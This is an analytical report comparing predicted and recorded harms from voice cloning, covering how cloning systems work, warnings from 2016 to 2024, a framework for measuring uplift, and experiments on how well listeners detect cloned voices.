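# Voice cloning: predicted harm, recorded harm, and what the comparison says about forecasting AI misuse

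## Voice cloning, and how a warning is checked against what happened

Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to produce synthetic speech that sounds like them. It grew out of text-to-speech, the technology that reads directions aloud in a car, and it has many ordinary uses, such as dubbing films or giving a new voice to someone who has lost their own through illness. Since 2016, researchers, officials and companies have warned that it would corrupt elections and cause a wave of fraud. Complaint files, surveys, insurance data and election studies collected since then now make it possible to check those warnings.

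*Voice Cloning* (2025), a survey of the field, found that some researchers reserve the term "voice cloning" for systems that need only a little speech from the target, while others apply it to anything that imitates a speaker. The broad sense suits a study of harm better because the person who answers the phone cannot tell which technique produced the voice.

### How software copies a voice

A cloning system starts either from typed words or from another person's speech. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the usual steps for typed words. Software turns the text into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. An acoustic model then predicts how those sounds should unfold, often as a spectrogram, which is a chart of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. A vocoder turns that prediction into sound. To imitate a particular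 person, the software uses a recording of them to compute a speaker embedding, a list of numbers summarising how they sound, and feeds it to the acoustic model.

The recording can be short because the software has already processed many other voices. Jia, Zhang and colleagues at Google trained a network to judge whether two clips came from the same speaker, using 36 million utterances from 18,000 people (*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, 2018). The network could then compute an embedding of 256 numbers from about five seconds of a stranger's speech, and a separate synthesiser used the embedding to generate new speech in that voice. The copies were recognisable but not very good. On a five-point scale, listeners rated their similarity to the real speaker at 3.28, compared with 4.67 for two genuine recordings of one person and 2.25 for recordings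 of two different people of the same sex. The team mentioned the risk of impersonation and reported that its synthetic voices were still easy to tell from real ones.

Microsoft's VALL-E took a different approach, described in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Audio-compression software converts sound into discrete codes, and a language model learns to predict those codes much as a chatbot predicts words. Given a text and a three-second clip of a new voice, the model speaks the text in that voice. Because it works from the clip itself rather than a summary of it, it also tends to reproduce the speaker's emotion and the echo of the room.

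Voice conversion starts from live or recorded speech. The software separates the speaker's words and pitch changes from the sound of their voice, then rebuilds the utterance with the target's embedding. A fraudster who wants to answer questions on the phone needs this to happen almost instantly. *MeanVC* (2025) reported a total delay of about 0.21 seconds on a single processor core for target voices that were not in the training data. *X-VC* (2026) achieved a closer likeness in English but needed more computing time. Generating speech from typed text has become nearly as quick. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave a wait of 97 milliseconds before the first sound, which is fast enough for a language model to supply the words and hold a conversation.

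Voice cloning is usually said to have gone from needing hours of audio to needing seconds over the past decade. That is roughly right, but the "hours" were never shown to be necessary. The figure comes from *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016), which built an English voice from 24.6 hours of one professional speaker. Those recordings were the collection behind Google's existing product, and nobody had tested how little would be enough. *WaveNet* also describes a single model that captured 109 voices from about 24 minutes of speech each, though its output was only babble. Two months later Adobe demonstrated VoCo, an editing tool that could generate new sentences in a speaker's voice after 20 minutes of recordings. Its developer told fxguide's *What sorcery is this?* that the demonstration used no deep learning; the program joined small pieces of real speech. By the spring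 of 2018 start-ups were offering do-it-yourself tools that needed one minute, and Google's five-second system followed in June. VALL-E reduced this to three seconds in 2023, and Qwen3-TTS advertises three seconds today.

The number of seconds of speech needed to clone a voice has barely changed since 2018, but the quality of the clones has improved a great deal. Developers now train models on far more speech from other people. VALL-E was trained on 60,000 hours of it, and Qwen3-TTS on more than five million. A developer has to do this training only once. The Qwen team released its models under a free licence, so a user needs no training data and no account with anyone. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer cannot recall a model after such a release and by default does not see what people do with it. This is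 one reason nobody can count fraudulent clones at the source. Cloning has also become easy to add to other systems. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes a video generator that outscored five dedicated cloning systems on speaker similarity after one small addition and a fairly short round of extra training.

Three seconds is a minimum, though, and longer or cleaner recordings still help. For the Turkish system in *Alania-2* (2026), similarity rose from 0.56 with five seconds of reference speech to 0.64–0.67 with twenty or thirty. Background noise only 12 decibels below the speech made the model skip 29–49 per cent of the words. A noisy party clip is therefore much less useful to a fraudster than a podcast clip of the same length.

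### The two predicted harms

*V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) sorted incident records, personal reports and online discussions into 82 risks of synthetic voices, ranging from labour rights to psychological harm. Only two kinds of harm are at issue here. In impersonation fraud, someone hands over money, or information that leads to money, believing they are dealing with a person they know or have reason to obey. In voter deception, a fake call or recording in the voice of a politician or official leads people to vote differently or stay at home. The BBC's *Should we fear an attack of the voice clones?* described a case of voter deception early in 2024, in which a voice much like President Biden's urged people in New Hampshire to "save" their votes for November.

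Most of the fraud warnings concern two schemes. One is the family emergency scam, also called a grandparent or distress scam. The caller poses as a relative in trouble, or as a lawyer or police officer acting for one, and asks for money. The story usually involves an arrest or a car accident, and the caller often begs the victim not to tell the rest of the family.

In business email compromise (BEC), someone posing as an executive or supplier gets a firm to send a payment to the wrong account. The request usually comes by email, but a phone call may support or replace it.

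Both schemes are older than cheap voice cloning. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) described the family version in *Telephone Scam Alleging a Relative Is in a Financial or Legal Crisis* (2014). It described the business version, including requests made by telephone, in *Business E-mail Compromise* (2015), which drew on complaints going back to 2009. IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) put a decade of exposed losses worldwide at $55.5 billion and did not mention cloned voices.

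In 2018, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described how callers posed as grandsons using only their own voices. They sobbed or claimed to have broken their nose in an accident to explain why they sounded wrong. Some waited for the victim to offer a name ("Steve, is that you?") and then posed as that person. Reported losses to people posing as family or friends reached $41 million in the year to October 2018, up from $26 million the year before. The FTC did not mention synthetic speech, but if the same rise had come five years later, it would have been very easy to blame on AI.

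### Capability, use, loss and uplift

Discussions of AI fraud often confuse four quantities that need different evidence. *Capability* is what the technology can do, such as clone a voice from three seconds of audio. *Use* is how often people do this in a fraud or a campaign. *Loss* is the total harm in the cases where they do. *Uplift* is the harm with the technology minus the harm that would have occurred without it.

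Laboratory tests can establish that a tool is able to clone a voice. Showing that criminals used a cloned voice is harder, because it means ruling out a human impersonator or some other AI tool. A victim's word is weak evidence, since people who sent cash to scammers in 2018 also believed they had been talking to a grandchild. Evidence that a scam involved AI doesn't show that it involved cloning either. Rafe Pilling of the security company Secureworks told the BBC that his worry was software able to hold thousands of phone conversations at once, and that voice cloning was the icing on the cake. A robot call in a generic voice should count as AI fraud but not as cloning.

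Nobody observes total loss directly, so researchers use recorded harm, which is the losses or incidents that appear in a complaint file, survey, claim or court record. How far recorded harm falls short of total loss depends largely on the reporting rate, the share of incidents that victims report to a given authority.

Uplift is the harm a tool adds, so measuring it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the tool. Suppose a fraudster clones a student's voice from a video, rings the student's grandmother and collects $10,000, and police find the software on the fraudster's laptop, so attribution is certain. If he could have got the same money by sobbing in his own voice, and would have done so, the uplift is zero. If there was a 60 per cent chance of that, and otherwise he would have got nothing, the expected uplift is $10,000 − 0.6 × $10,000 = $4,000. But if the grandmother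 would have hung up, he might well have tried someone else, and whatever he took from that person must also be subtracted. The uplift is the full $10,000 only if there would have been no fraud at all without the software.

The same subtraction works for a whole country. Uplift is the loss in cloned-voice cases minus what the same criminals would have taken by other means, so it can't exceed the loss, leaving aside indirect harms such as a parent ignoring a real call for help. If the attribution is sound, the loss is at least as large as the recorded harm. As an estimate of uplift, a recorded total can be far too low because many losses go unreported, or far too high because criminals would have taken much of the money anyway. If one dollar in five gets reported, $10 million on file means $50 million lost, and if criminals would have taken four-fifths of that anyway, the uplift is $10 million.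 The two errors will rarely cancel exactly in real figures. For elections, uplift is measured in votes. A fake recording may reach a million people, but its uplift is the number who voted differently from how they would have if the campaign behind it had used an ordinary smear instead.

Other writers define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that leading organisations contradict one another: the research institute RAND counted any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute had malicious users in mind, and OpenAI applied the word to differences between versions of a model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the advantage a determined user gains over the documents, search engines and software already available. That is close to the sense used here, but it measures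 ability, and a fraudster who becomes able to imitate any voice may not make more money. The closest concept is the "marginal risk" of Kapoor and colleagues, the risk to society beyond that from existing technology. They looked at research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, and found that most of it had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Experimenters can give AI to half of a group of volunteers and withhold it from the rest, but no one can do that with working criminals, so any estimate of uplift in fraud has to rest on indirect comparison.

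### Warnings and resolvable forecasts

A warning states that something could happen, whereas a resolvable forecast gives a quantity, a date and a data source, so that anyone can later check whether it was right. In IEEE Spectrum's *Forging Voices and Faces*, from May 2018, a software analyst thought it "not unreasonable to think that you could fool a large group of people". No later event could have proved him wrong, because he said only that it could happen. The FBI went further in 2015, when it assessed with high confidence that BEC victims and losses would keep increasing. That assessment gave a direction and implied a source, the bureau's own complaint data, but it gave no amount or date. A resolvable forecast for cloning might have been that IC3 would record more than $100 million in losses in 2025 to family emergency scams that used a cloned voice. Even this could be checked only if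 IC3 counted such cases separately, and because it concerns recorded harm, it could prove right in a year when uplift was close to zero.

Warnings can still be useful, especially when the precaution is easy to take. In 2015 IC3 advised firms to confirm large transfers through a second channel, such as a phone call. A finance department that learns software can copy its director's voice has good reason to tighten that rule and make the call itself, to a number it already has, even without an estimate of national losses. The FTC gave grandparents much the same advice in 2018, and it works equally well against a cloned voice and a crying stranger who pretends to be a grandchild. A warning that people heed may also prevent the harm it describes, so a decade with little recorded harm does not show that the warning was unwise.

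Vague warnings don't help a government divide one budget among several dangers, because it can't rank them knowing only that each "could" cause harm. Alarm can also do harm. Sam Jeffers, whose group Who Targets Me monitors political advertising, told the BBC that warnings about AI might inadvertently make people lose faith in things they can trust.

This report compares the harm that people predicted from voice cloning with the harm that followed, to see what the comparison can teach about forecasting harm from other AI capabilities. The comparison depends on exactly what the warnings predicted, and on how much a convincing voice helps a fraudster get a payment or a propagandist change a vote. It also depends on how each harm figure was produced, including those from companies that sell protection, and on how much of the recorded harm would have happened without voice cloning. Where warnings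 and records disagree, the warnings may have been wrong, the records may have missed most of the harm, or people may have protected themselves in time.

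## What was predicted between 2016 and 2024

Warnings about voice cloning began before the public had a tool to try. When Adobe demonstrated VoCo in November 2016, the comedian and event co-host Jordan Peele joked that its developer could get into big trouble, then worried about the tool falling into the wrong hands. The Next Web's *Adobe's upcoming audio tool lets you synthesize speech in anyone's voice* (2016) told readers to get ready for "a whole new universe of scams and conspiracy theories". Adobe still had not released VoCo in 2018.

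### The first demonstrations

Matt Lewis of the security company NCC Group gave one of the earliest specific warnings. Archer News' *"Magic" voice editor stirs concern over possible voice fraud & trickery* (2016) reported that he thought attackers might pose as a victim's friends or loved ones to get secrets from the victim or pressure them into doing something. The article connected this with the grandparent scam and with staged kidnappings, in which a caller pretends to hold a relative hostage. It also warned that a copied voice might get an attacker into a customer's bank account without deceiving any person, because several large banks let customers identify themselves by voice or planned to.

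Lyrebird, a start-up in Montreal, published an ethics statement alongside its product in the spring of 2017. The statement, quoted in Techdirt's *New Tools Allow Voice Patterns To Be Cloned* (2017), warned of fraud, identity theft and "misleading diplomats", and questioned whether courts could keep treating recordings as strong evidence. The company hoped that publicity would protect people. The statement also advertised the product's quality, which is a reason to read it with some care.

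Techdirt also repeated two figures from The Economist. In tests, cloned voices fooled software like that used by banks 80 per cent of the time, and people recognised a clone only half the time. Both figures measure how well cloned voices could deceive, not how often they were used or what losses followed.

By 2018 much of the concern was about politics. In an NPR report carried by the Boston broadcaster GBH, Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, called the technology "a potential threat to democracy". He also worried that genuine recordings could be dismissed as fake. He said that if the *Access Hollywood* tape, on which Donald Trump boasted about forcing himself on women, had come out in 2018 instead of 2016, Trump could have called it a fake with some credibility. David Doermann, who ran a Pentagon programme for detecting manipulated media, imagined fake audio, video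 and photographs combined to convince people of a major event that never happened. He thought this might cause riots or lead a government to act on false information. IEEE Spectrum also raised the risks of blackmail and invented statements by company bosses.

### Two long accounts of the threat

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was the most influential early attempt to work out how AI would change crime. Its 26 authors came from universities, research institutes, companies and campaign groups, and it grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It covered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

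Much of Brundage and colleagues' argument is about the labour an attack requires. A fraudster who writes to someone while posing as a colleague must first find a worthwhile target, learn who that person's colleagues are, and compose something believable. This takes skill and time, so the more people he targets, the less convincing each attempt is likely to be. If software does the work, more criminals can carry out the attack, each can attempt it more often, and more targets become worth the effort. The paper calls this the expansion of an existing threat.

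"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) classed voice cloning as a new threat. It argued that most people can't imitate someone else's voice realistically, and that there was no obvious reason why synthetic voices should not become indistinguishable from real recordings unless someone built in a means of authentication. If a fraud is new, we should expect voice cloning to account for nearly all of the loss, but if the fraud already existed, it may account for very little. The family emergency scam existed before voice cloning, so the paper's argument about labour fits it better.

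Brundage and colleagues said that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts", and they described what would happen if nobody developed adequate defences. They reported one figure with a deadline, from a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62 per cent of respondents believed that attackers would use AI within twelve months. The question covered cyberattacks in general. The prediction would also have been hard to check because, as Brundage and colleagues pointed out, an attack that uses AI can look much like human work or simple automation.

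In *Deep Fakes*, law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) wrote mostly about elections and public life, but they also foresaw that a fake kidnapper might extract a ransom more easily with a recording of the supposed hostage. To interfere with an election, they argued, a false recording of a candidate must appear early enough to circulate but too late for the candidate to rebut it. They compared this with the professional basketball draft, where a fake video could make cautious teams pass over a star, and nobody could reverse their choices once the truth came out.

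*Deep Fakes* takes its real example from the French election of 2017, when Russian operatives stole documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, altered some and published them all. The operation failed, partly because the documents were dull and partly because the campaign and the press had time to expose the flaws. A convincing recording of Macron saying something shocking, released as the polls opened, might have done more damage. The paper concludes that such interventions, if executed and timed well enough, "are bound to tip an outcome sooner or later".

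The reasoning behind "bound to" is that many people want to interfere in elections and lack only the means, which would spread because cloning needs no scarce material such as plutonium. This is a good reason to expect many fakes but a weaker reason to expect a changed result, because a fake must also alter enough votes in a close enough race. Chesney and Citron did not estimate how often that would happen. They also gave the name "liar's dividend" to the problem Farid had described, in which a politician benefits by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. He can do so even if nobody has cloned his voice.

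### Regulators and an expert ranking

Around 2019, Axios' *Defending against audio deepfakes before it's too late* predicted that fake audio in the United States would most likely worsen "political mayhem, spam calls and white-collar crime". Siwei Lyu, who worked on detection at the State University of New York at Albany, expected that software would probably be able to say anything in a given person's voice "in a couple years". Sam Gregory of the human-rights group WITNESS was more worried about countries such as India and Brazil, where false stories already spread through private messaging apps.

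The FTC held a workshop on voice cloning in January 2020. The agency's announcement, *You Don't Say* (2020), started from two existing frauds, the grandparent scam and the false order from a boss to wire money, and said cloning "may make it harder" for people to recognise them. This modest claim comes closer to a prediction about uplift than most of the others. Commissioner Rohit Chopra went further in his *Opening Remarks* (2020), saying that deepfakes, disinformation and distrust "will accelerate" once people lose control of their biometric data. He suggested new laws, licensing and export controls "rather than waiting for massive harm to occur".

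At the same workshop, US Justice Department prosecutor Mona Sedky proposed another reason for criminals to use the technology. She said, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, that online criminals would prefer not to communicate with their victims because doing so leaves "fingerprints". If criminals mainly want to hide their own voices, an artificial voice that resembles nobody would work just as well. Later that year, Techdirt's *Get Ready for Deepfakes to be Used in Financial Scams* (2020) warned that the next big financial crime "might involve deepfakes".

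In February 2019, University College London held a two-day workshop to compare the danger of voice cloning with that of other possible crimes. The 31 participants were 14 academics, ten people from police, defence and other public bodies, and seven from companies. The organisers had collected the crimes from research, news and fiction, looking up to 15 years ahead. In small groups, the participants judged each crime by the harm it would do, the profit to the criminal, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to defeat.

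For each of these four questions, a group arranged sticky notes on a grid of seven columns, which ran from least to most worrying and held one, two, three, four, three, two and one notes. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the scores across six groups and rescaled them so that all four questions had the same mean and spread. They then calculated the severity of each crime as

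min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit).

Because the ranking uses the smaller of the two sums, a crime must be both feasible and damaging to rank high. In an invented example, a crime that scores 2.0 for feasibility and 0.3 for damage gets 0.3, and ranks below one that scores 0.8 for both.

*'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), the university's announcement, reported that participants placed audio and video impersonation first out of 18 crimes, above driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing and AI-written fake news. They imagined criminals posing as elderly people's children on video calls to get money, talking their way into secure systems by phone, or faking videos of public figures. Profit was impersonation's lowest score, though still high, because participants expected individuals to be easier targets than institutions. They doubted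 that software could detect fakes in the long run and thought the only effective defence might be for people to become more suspicious.

The ranking doesn't measure the absolute size of the harm. The grid had only one place in its most worrying column, so some crime had to fill it even if every participant considered all of them trivial. Participants also judged harm on the assumption that the crime succeeded. The top-ranked category covered both audio and video, and both fraud and politics, so there is no separate rank for cloned voices on the telephone.

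### Warnings in the present tense

In March 2023 the FTC told consumers that scammers were using AI to enhance family emergency schemes. A scammer needed only a cloning program and a short clip of a relative's voice, which he could find online. The 2020 warning was about what cloning might do to these scams, but the agency now treated cloning as part of them. A year later, the FTC's *Approaches to Address AI-enabled Voice Cloning* (2024) announced the winners of a competition for defences and referred to "present and emerging harms".

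In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that could copy a voice from a 15-second sample, and said it would not release it widely yet because of the risk of misuse, particularly in an election year. It also recommended that banks stop using voices to identify customers. Holding back a finished product means giving up sales, so the decision is better evidence of real concern than a press statement would be. But it doesn't show how much harm cloning would cause, and it could not keep cloning away from criminals. Other companies were selling basic tools for as little as a dollar a month, according to a Financial Times investigation cited in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes* (2024).

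The same guide reported that audio might be a bigger threat than video to the elections of 2024 and 2025. Olga Yurkova of the Ukrainian fact-checking group StopFake pointed out that fake audio is cheaper to make, contains fewer clues that it is fake and spreads easily through chat apps. Automated calls could also deliver it straight to older people, who vote in large numbers. Four of the six election and human-rights cases that WITNESS examined most closely in the previous year were audio fakes, but it had picked those cases for their impact, so they are weak evidence about fakes in general. The journalist Craig Silverman had told GIJN in 2022 that elections were probably most vulnerable in the last 48 hours. Chesney and Citron had made the same argument without giving a number of hours.

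The World Economic Forum's 2024 report ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk for the next two years. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) describes this as a ranking of AI-driven misinformation, but the Forum's category included falsehoods produced by any means. The ranking also reflected survey respondents' worries, and cloned voices were at most a small part of those.

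### Form, timing and size

The table sets out what each of the main warnings committed its authors to, and whether it amounts to a resolvable forecast.

| Warning | Harm named | How it would happen | When | How much | Resolvable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Lewis in Archer News, 2016 | Secrets or actions extracted from victims | Caller poses as a friend or loved one | No date | Not given | No |
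| Lyrebird in Techdirt, 2017 | Fraud, misled diplomats, doubtful evidence | Users copy a voice from one minute of speech | No date | Not given | No |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Impersonation and disinformation | Synthetic voices become indistinguishable from real ones | Plausible within five years | Not given | The capability, roughly; not the harm |
| Chesney and Citron, 2018 | Ransom fraud; a changed election result | Recording supports a lie, or appears too late to rebut | "Sooner or later" | At least one election | It can come true but never fail |
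| Siwei Lyu and Axios, about 2019 | Political mayhem, spam calls, white-collar crime | Software says any words in a chosen voice | "A couple years" for the capability | Not given | The capability, roughly; not the harm |
| FTC workshop, 2020 | Family emergency scams, wire fraud | Victims find impostors harder to recognise | No date | Not given | No |
| University College London, 2020 | Fraud, break-ins to secure systems, political manipulation | People trust what they see and hear | 15 years | First of 18 crimes | Only if someone measured all 18 |
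| FTC consumer alert, 2023 | Family emergency scams | Scammer clones a relative from an online clip | Already happening | Not given | Its existence; not its size |
| OpenAI on Voice Engine, 2024 | Misuse of voices, including in elections and banking | Short sample is enough | Election year 2024 | Not given | No |
| World Economic Forum, 2024 | Misinformation of all kinds | Not specific to voices | Two years | First among global risks | Only against the other risks |
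| GIJN, 2024 | Deceived voters | Cheap audio spreads by chat app and automated call | 2024 and 2025 | Possibly more than fake video | With an agreed measure of effect |

Predictions were most specific about who would be attacked and how. By the end of 2016 the family emergency scam and the fake kidnapping had appeared in print as likely uses, and by early 2020 so had the false order to pay a supplier. Criminals were already running all of these frauds by other means, so predicting them took less foresight than it may seem. Some authors also named so many possibilities that a few were likely to come true. *Deep Fakes* lists eleven scenarios just for harm to society, including a false missile warning for Los Angeles and a faked confession that US officials were planning an outrage abroad. University College London's ranking is more informative because participants who moved one crime up had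 to move another down.

For elections, researchers mostly pictured a fake video of a famous person. Raza classified 438 papers on deepfake detection published from 2017 to 2025 and found that 276 of the 389 addressing a particular threat were about video of public figures. Another 111 dealt with audio, almost entirely prerecorded, and none of the 389 focused mainly on live deception. Detection papers are only indirect evidence of what people expected, because researchers also choose topics for which datasets exist. Still, specialists spent years preparing for a different kind of attack from a fraudulent phone call to a grandmother.

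The dates attached to the warnings usually concern capability. Lyu predicted good software but did not say when it would lead to large losses. Brundage and colleagues considered the next five years and the London workshop considered the next 15, but these periods were not deadlines by which anything had to happen. Silverman's 48 hours is precise, but it refers to when a fake would do the most damage. Testing it would require comparing the effects of late and early fakes, not just counting how many appeared in the last two days.

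None of the warnings in the table includes a number of victims, a sum of money or a probability for the harm that cloned voices would do, though Chopra warned of "massive harm" and GIJN of "potentially disastrous consequences" for fragile democracies. The numbers that do appear are test results, such as the share of clones that got past a bank's software, or places in a ranking. In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte projected American fraud losses in dollars, but only for generative AI as a whole.

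### Contemporary doubts

Some of the people who gave these warnings also gave reasons to doubt them. Lewis thought criminals would struggle to collect 20 minutes of a victim's speech without the victim noticing. He also doubted that VoCo would easily defeat banks' voice checks. A computer can detect differences between a clone and a real voice that a person can't hear, and because VoCo produced identical audio each time, a bank could recognise a repeated clip. His objection about the length of the sample was soon out of date, because by the following spring Lyrebird was asking for only one minute of speech.

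Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, listened to Lyrebird's samples for Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice* (2017). He heard a buzz and a faint robotic quality, and noticed no breaths or lip smacks. He thought convincing real-time imitation was still a few years away. He said experts would probably still be able to identify altered audio, "but I'm not saying that everybody will check". Axios was more hopeful about detection, reporting that the best system in an international competition had made mistakes only 0.22 per cent of the time. Such a system could protect a bank that screens its calls, but not someone without a detector on their phone.

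Adam Finkelstein of Princeton University, one of VoCo's developers, raised a different kind of doubt. He told Emery (2017), in *Technology edits voices like text*, that society had been through this with photographs. Photo-editing software had started a long argument about whether anyone could trust pictures in the news, and then people became a little more sceptical. At the FTC's workshop, Rupal Patel, whose company made synthetic voices for people who could not speak, likewise called awareness one of the biggest safeguards, VentureBeat reported. The comparison with photographs works better for politics than for fraud. A newspaper can check a suspicious recording before publishing it, but someone who believes a grandchild is in jail may have only a few minutes to decide and nobody to ask.

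WITNESS summed up its position as "Prepare, don't panic", accepting the danger and objecting mainly to the tone. Lewis, Baumann and Finkelstein similarly discussed whether the copies were good enough and whether people would learn to distrust them. None of the three suggested that a better voice might add little to a fraud that already worked without one.

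## How well cloned voices deceive listeners

Researchers can check the forecasts about capability by playing voices to volunteers. In some experiments, listeners decide whether a voice is real or synthetic. In others, they decide whether two clips come from the same person, which is closer to what happens in a fraud. A father answering the phone wants to know whether the caller is his daughter, and unless warned, he probably won't wonder whether the voice is software. A clone with a faint buzz may still sound like her on a bad line, and a synthetic voice can be flawless without sounding like her.

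### Real or synthetic?

In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested whether 529 people could tell real speech from speech generated by software trained on long recordings of the same speaker. They used two speakers, a woman speaking English and a woman speaking Mandarin. About half of the volunteers heard single clips and judged each one real or fake. They were right 70 per cent of the time, with little difference between the languages, and hearing five examples of fakes beforehand helped only slightly. The other volunteers heard the same sentence from both the woman and the software, and picked out the fake 86 per cent of the time, but someone on the phone has no genuine recording of the same words for comparison.

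The single-clip results show why one accuracy figure can mislead. Listeners correctly identified 1,841 of the 2,522 fake clips, a hit rate of 73.0 per cent. They also called 837 of the 2,598 real clips fake, a false-alarm rate of 32.2 per cent. A listener who always answered "fake" would have had a perfect hit rate but would also have rejected every real clip, for an overall accuracy of 49 per cent.

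Psychologists separate the ability to hear a difference from the habit of suspicion with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. For these listeners d′ is 0.61 − (−0.46), or 1.07. A listener who labels 99 per cent of the fakes and 99 per cent of the real clips as fake gets a d′ of zero, because he can't tell them apart.

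False alarms matter a great deal for family calls because nearly all of them are genuine. Suppose that one in every 1,000 calls a mother gets from her family uses a cloned voice, and that she judges voices as well as these volunteers did. She would have a 73 per cent chance of catching the fake, but she would also suspect about 322 of the 999 real calls and would soon stop listening for fakes.

Newer commercial clones are harder to detect. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs, the service behind the fake Biden call, to clone the voices of 220 Americans from only two recorded responses each. Three hundred listeners then judged clips one at a time, half of them real. They correctly labelled 60.8 per cent of the clones and 67.4 per cent of the real voices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

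Listeners were more accurate with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a small follow-up, median accuracy was 77 per cent for unscripted clips and 57 per cent for scripted ones, but the follow-up had too few clips to separate the effects of length and spontaneity. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. This may work less well against live voice conversion, because the fraudster supplies the hesitations of natural speech.

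In October 2024, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues found that listeners judged clones to be human almost as often as they did real people (*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, 2025). They made 40 clones, again with ElevenLabs, from about four minutes of speech each, and played single sentences to 50 British listeners. The listeners called the clones human 58 per cent of the time and the real people 62 per cent. In a repeat with 50 new listeners, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent. Listeners called ElevenLabs' generic voices, which imitate nobody in particular, human only about 40 per cent of the time. The team had removed breaths, clicks and background noise from all the recordings, which probably made the task harder, since recordings of real people normally contain such sounds.

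The largest of these experiments is an online game described in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). Its 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments about fakes from 138 systems. Since a 2021 round of the same game, accuracy on fakes had fallen only slightly, from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent, but accuracy on real speech had fallen from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear flaws as well as before but have become more suspicious.

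That explanation is incomplete. If players had only become more suspicious, they should have caught more fakes too. With the d′ of 2021, the false-alarm rate of 2026 would go with a hit rate of about 80 per cent, well above the actual 71.2. So players probably also found real and fake speech harder to tell apart. The new round had a much wider range of fakes, and the game played the most deceptive ones more often, so the change may not reflect the players' hearing. For commercial systems alone, players caught 61.3 per cent of fakes, very close to the result from Barrington and colleagues. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech.)

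Training does not seem to stop listeners from being deceived. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), two forensic voice examiners caught 94 per cent of fully synthetic English sentences from an older system but only 65 per cent of those from ElevenLabs. Two examiners are too few to represent their profession, but both were listening for fakes.

*What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) reports a far more encouraging result. Participants watched video clips in in-person sessions. The 31 with ordinary hearing caught 90.3 per cent of the clips in which only the voice was fake, and wrongly rejected 11.2 per cent of authentic ones. They could see the speaker's face, so a voice that didn't fit it may have given the fake away, a clue that listeners don't have on a phone call.

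| Experiment | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues, two voices | 73.0% | 32.2% | 1.07 |
| Müller and Choong, 2021 round | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 round | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 |
| Barrington and colleagues, commercial clones | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.73 |
| Lavan and colleagues, commercial clones | 42% | 38% | 0.10 |
| Lavan and colleagues, repeat | 30% | 28% | 0.13 |
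| Pasternak and colleagues, fake voices in video | 90.3% | 11.2% | 2.51 |

The d′ values for Lavan and colleagues are averages across listeners; the others are calculated from the overall percentages in the table. Differences in the quality of the fakes and the kind of clip explain much of the spread, so an average across such experiments is a poor guide to a particular call. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a review of 56 papers that put average accuracy for audio at 62 per cent, but that figure rested on only eight estimates. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used actual scam scripts and found accuracy of 37.5 per cent, worse than guessing, but it had only 22 participants and used generic voices.

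### The same person?

Barrington and colleagues played another 304 listeners pairs of clips with different words and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told the listeners that some voices might be synthetic. When both clips were real and came from the same person, the median listener said "same" every time. When one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other, the median listener said "same" 83.3 per cent of the time. For two real people chosen because they sounded alike, the figure was 11.1 per cent, so the listeners weren't just saying "same" to everything.

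*VIPBench* (2026), a larger test with 1,290 listeners, found that clones deceived listeners less often. Listeners mistook a clone for its source about 59 per cent of the time, and mistook one real speaker for another about 26 per cent of the time. *VIPBench* kept every judgment, whereas Barrington and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check. Careless answers would pull both *VIPBench* figures towards 50 per cent, which may explain part of the difference between the studies. Less accurate clones could also have lowered the 59 per cent figure.

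The listeners in both experiments were comparing strangers' voices. A mother may notice an odd vowel or a wrong rhythm in a clone of her daughter's voice that a stranger would miss. In *Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity*, Roswandowitz, Kathiresan and colleagues (2024) taught 25 people to recognise four men by voice. The participants then matched voices to speakers correctly 87 per cent of the time with natural speech and 69 per cent with clones. The clones came from an older conversion method and spoke two-word German sentences, so current software would probably produce more convincing ones. The participants also knew the four voices less well than people usually know a relative's.

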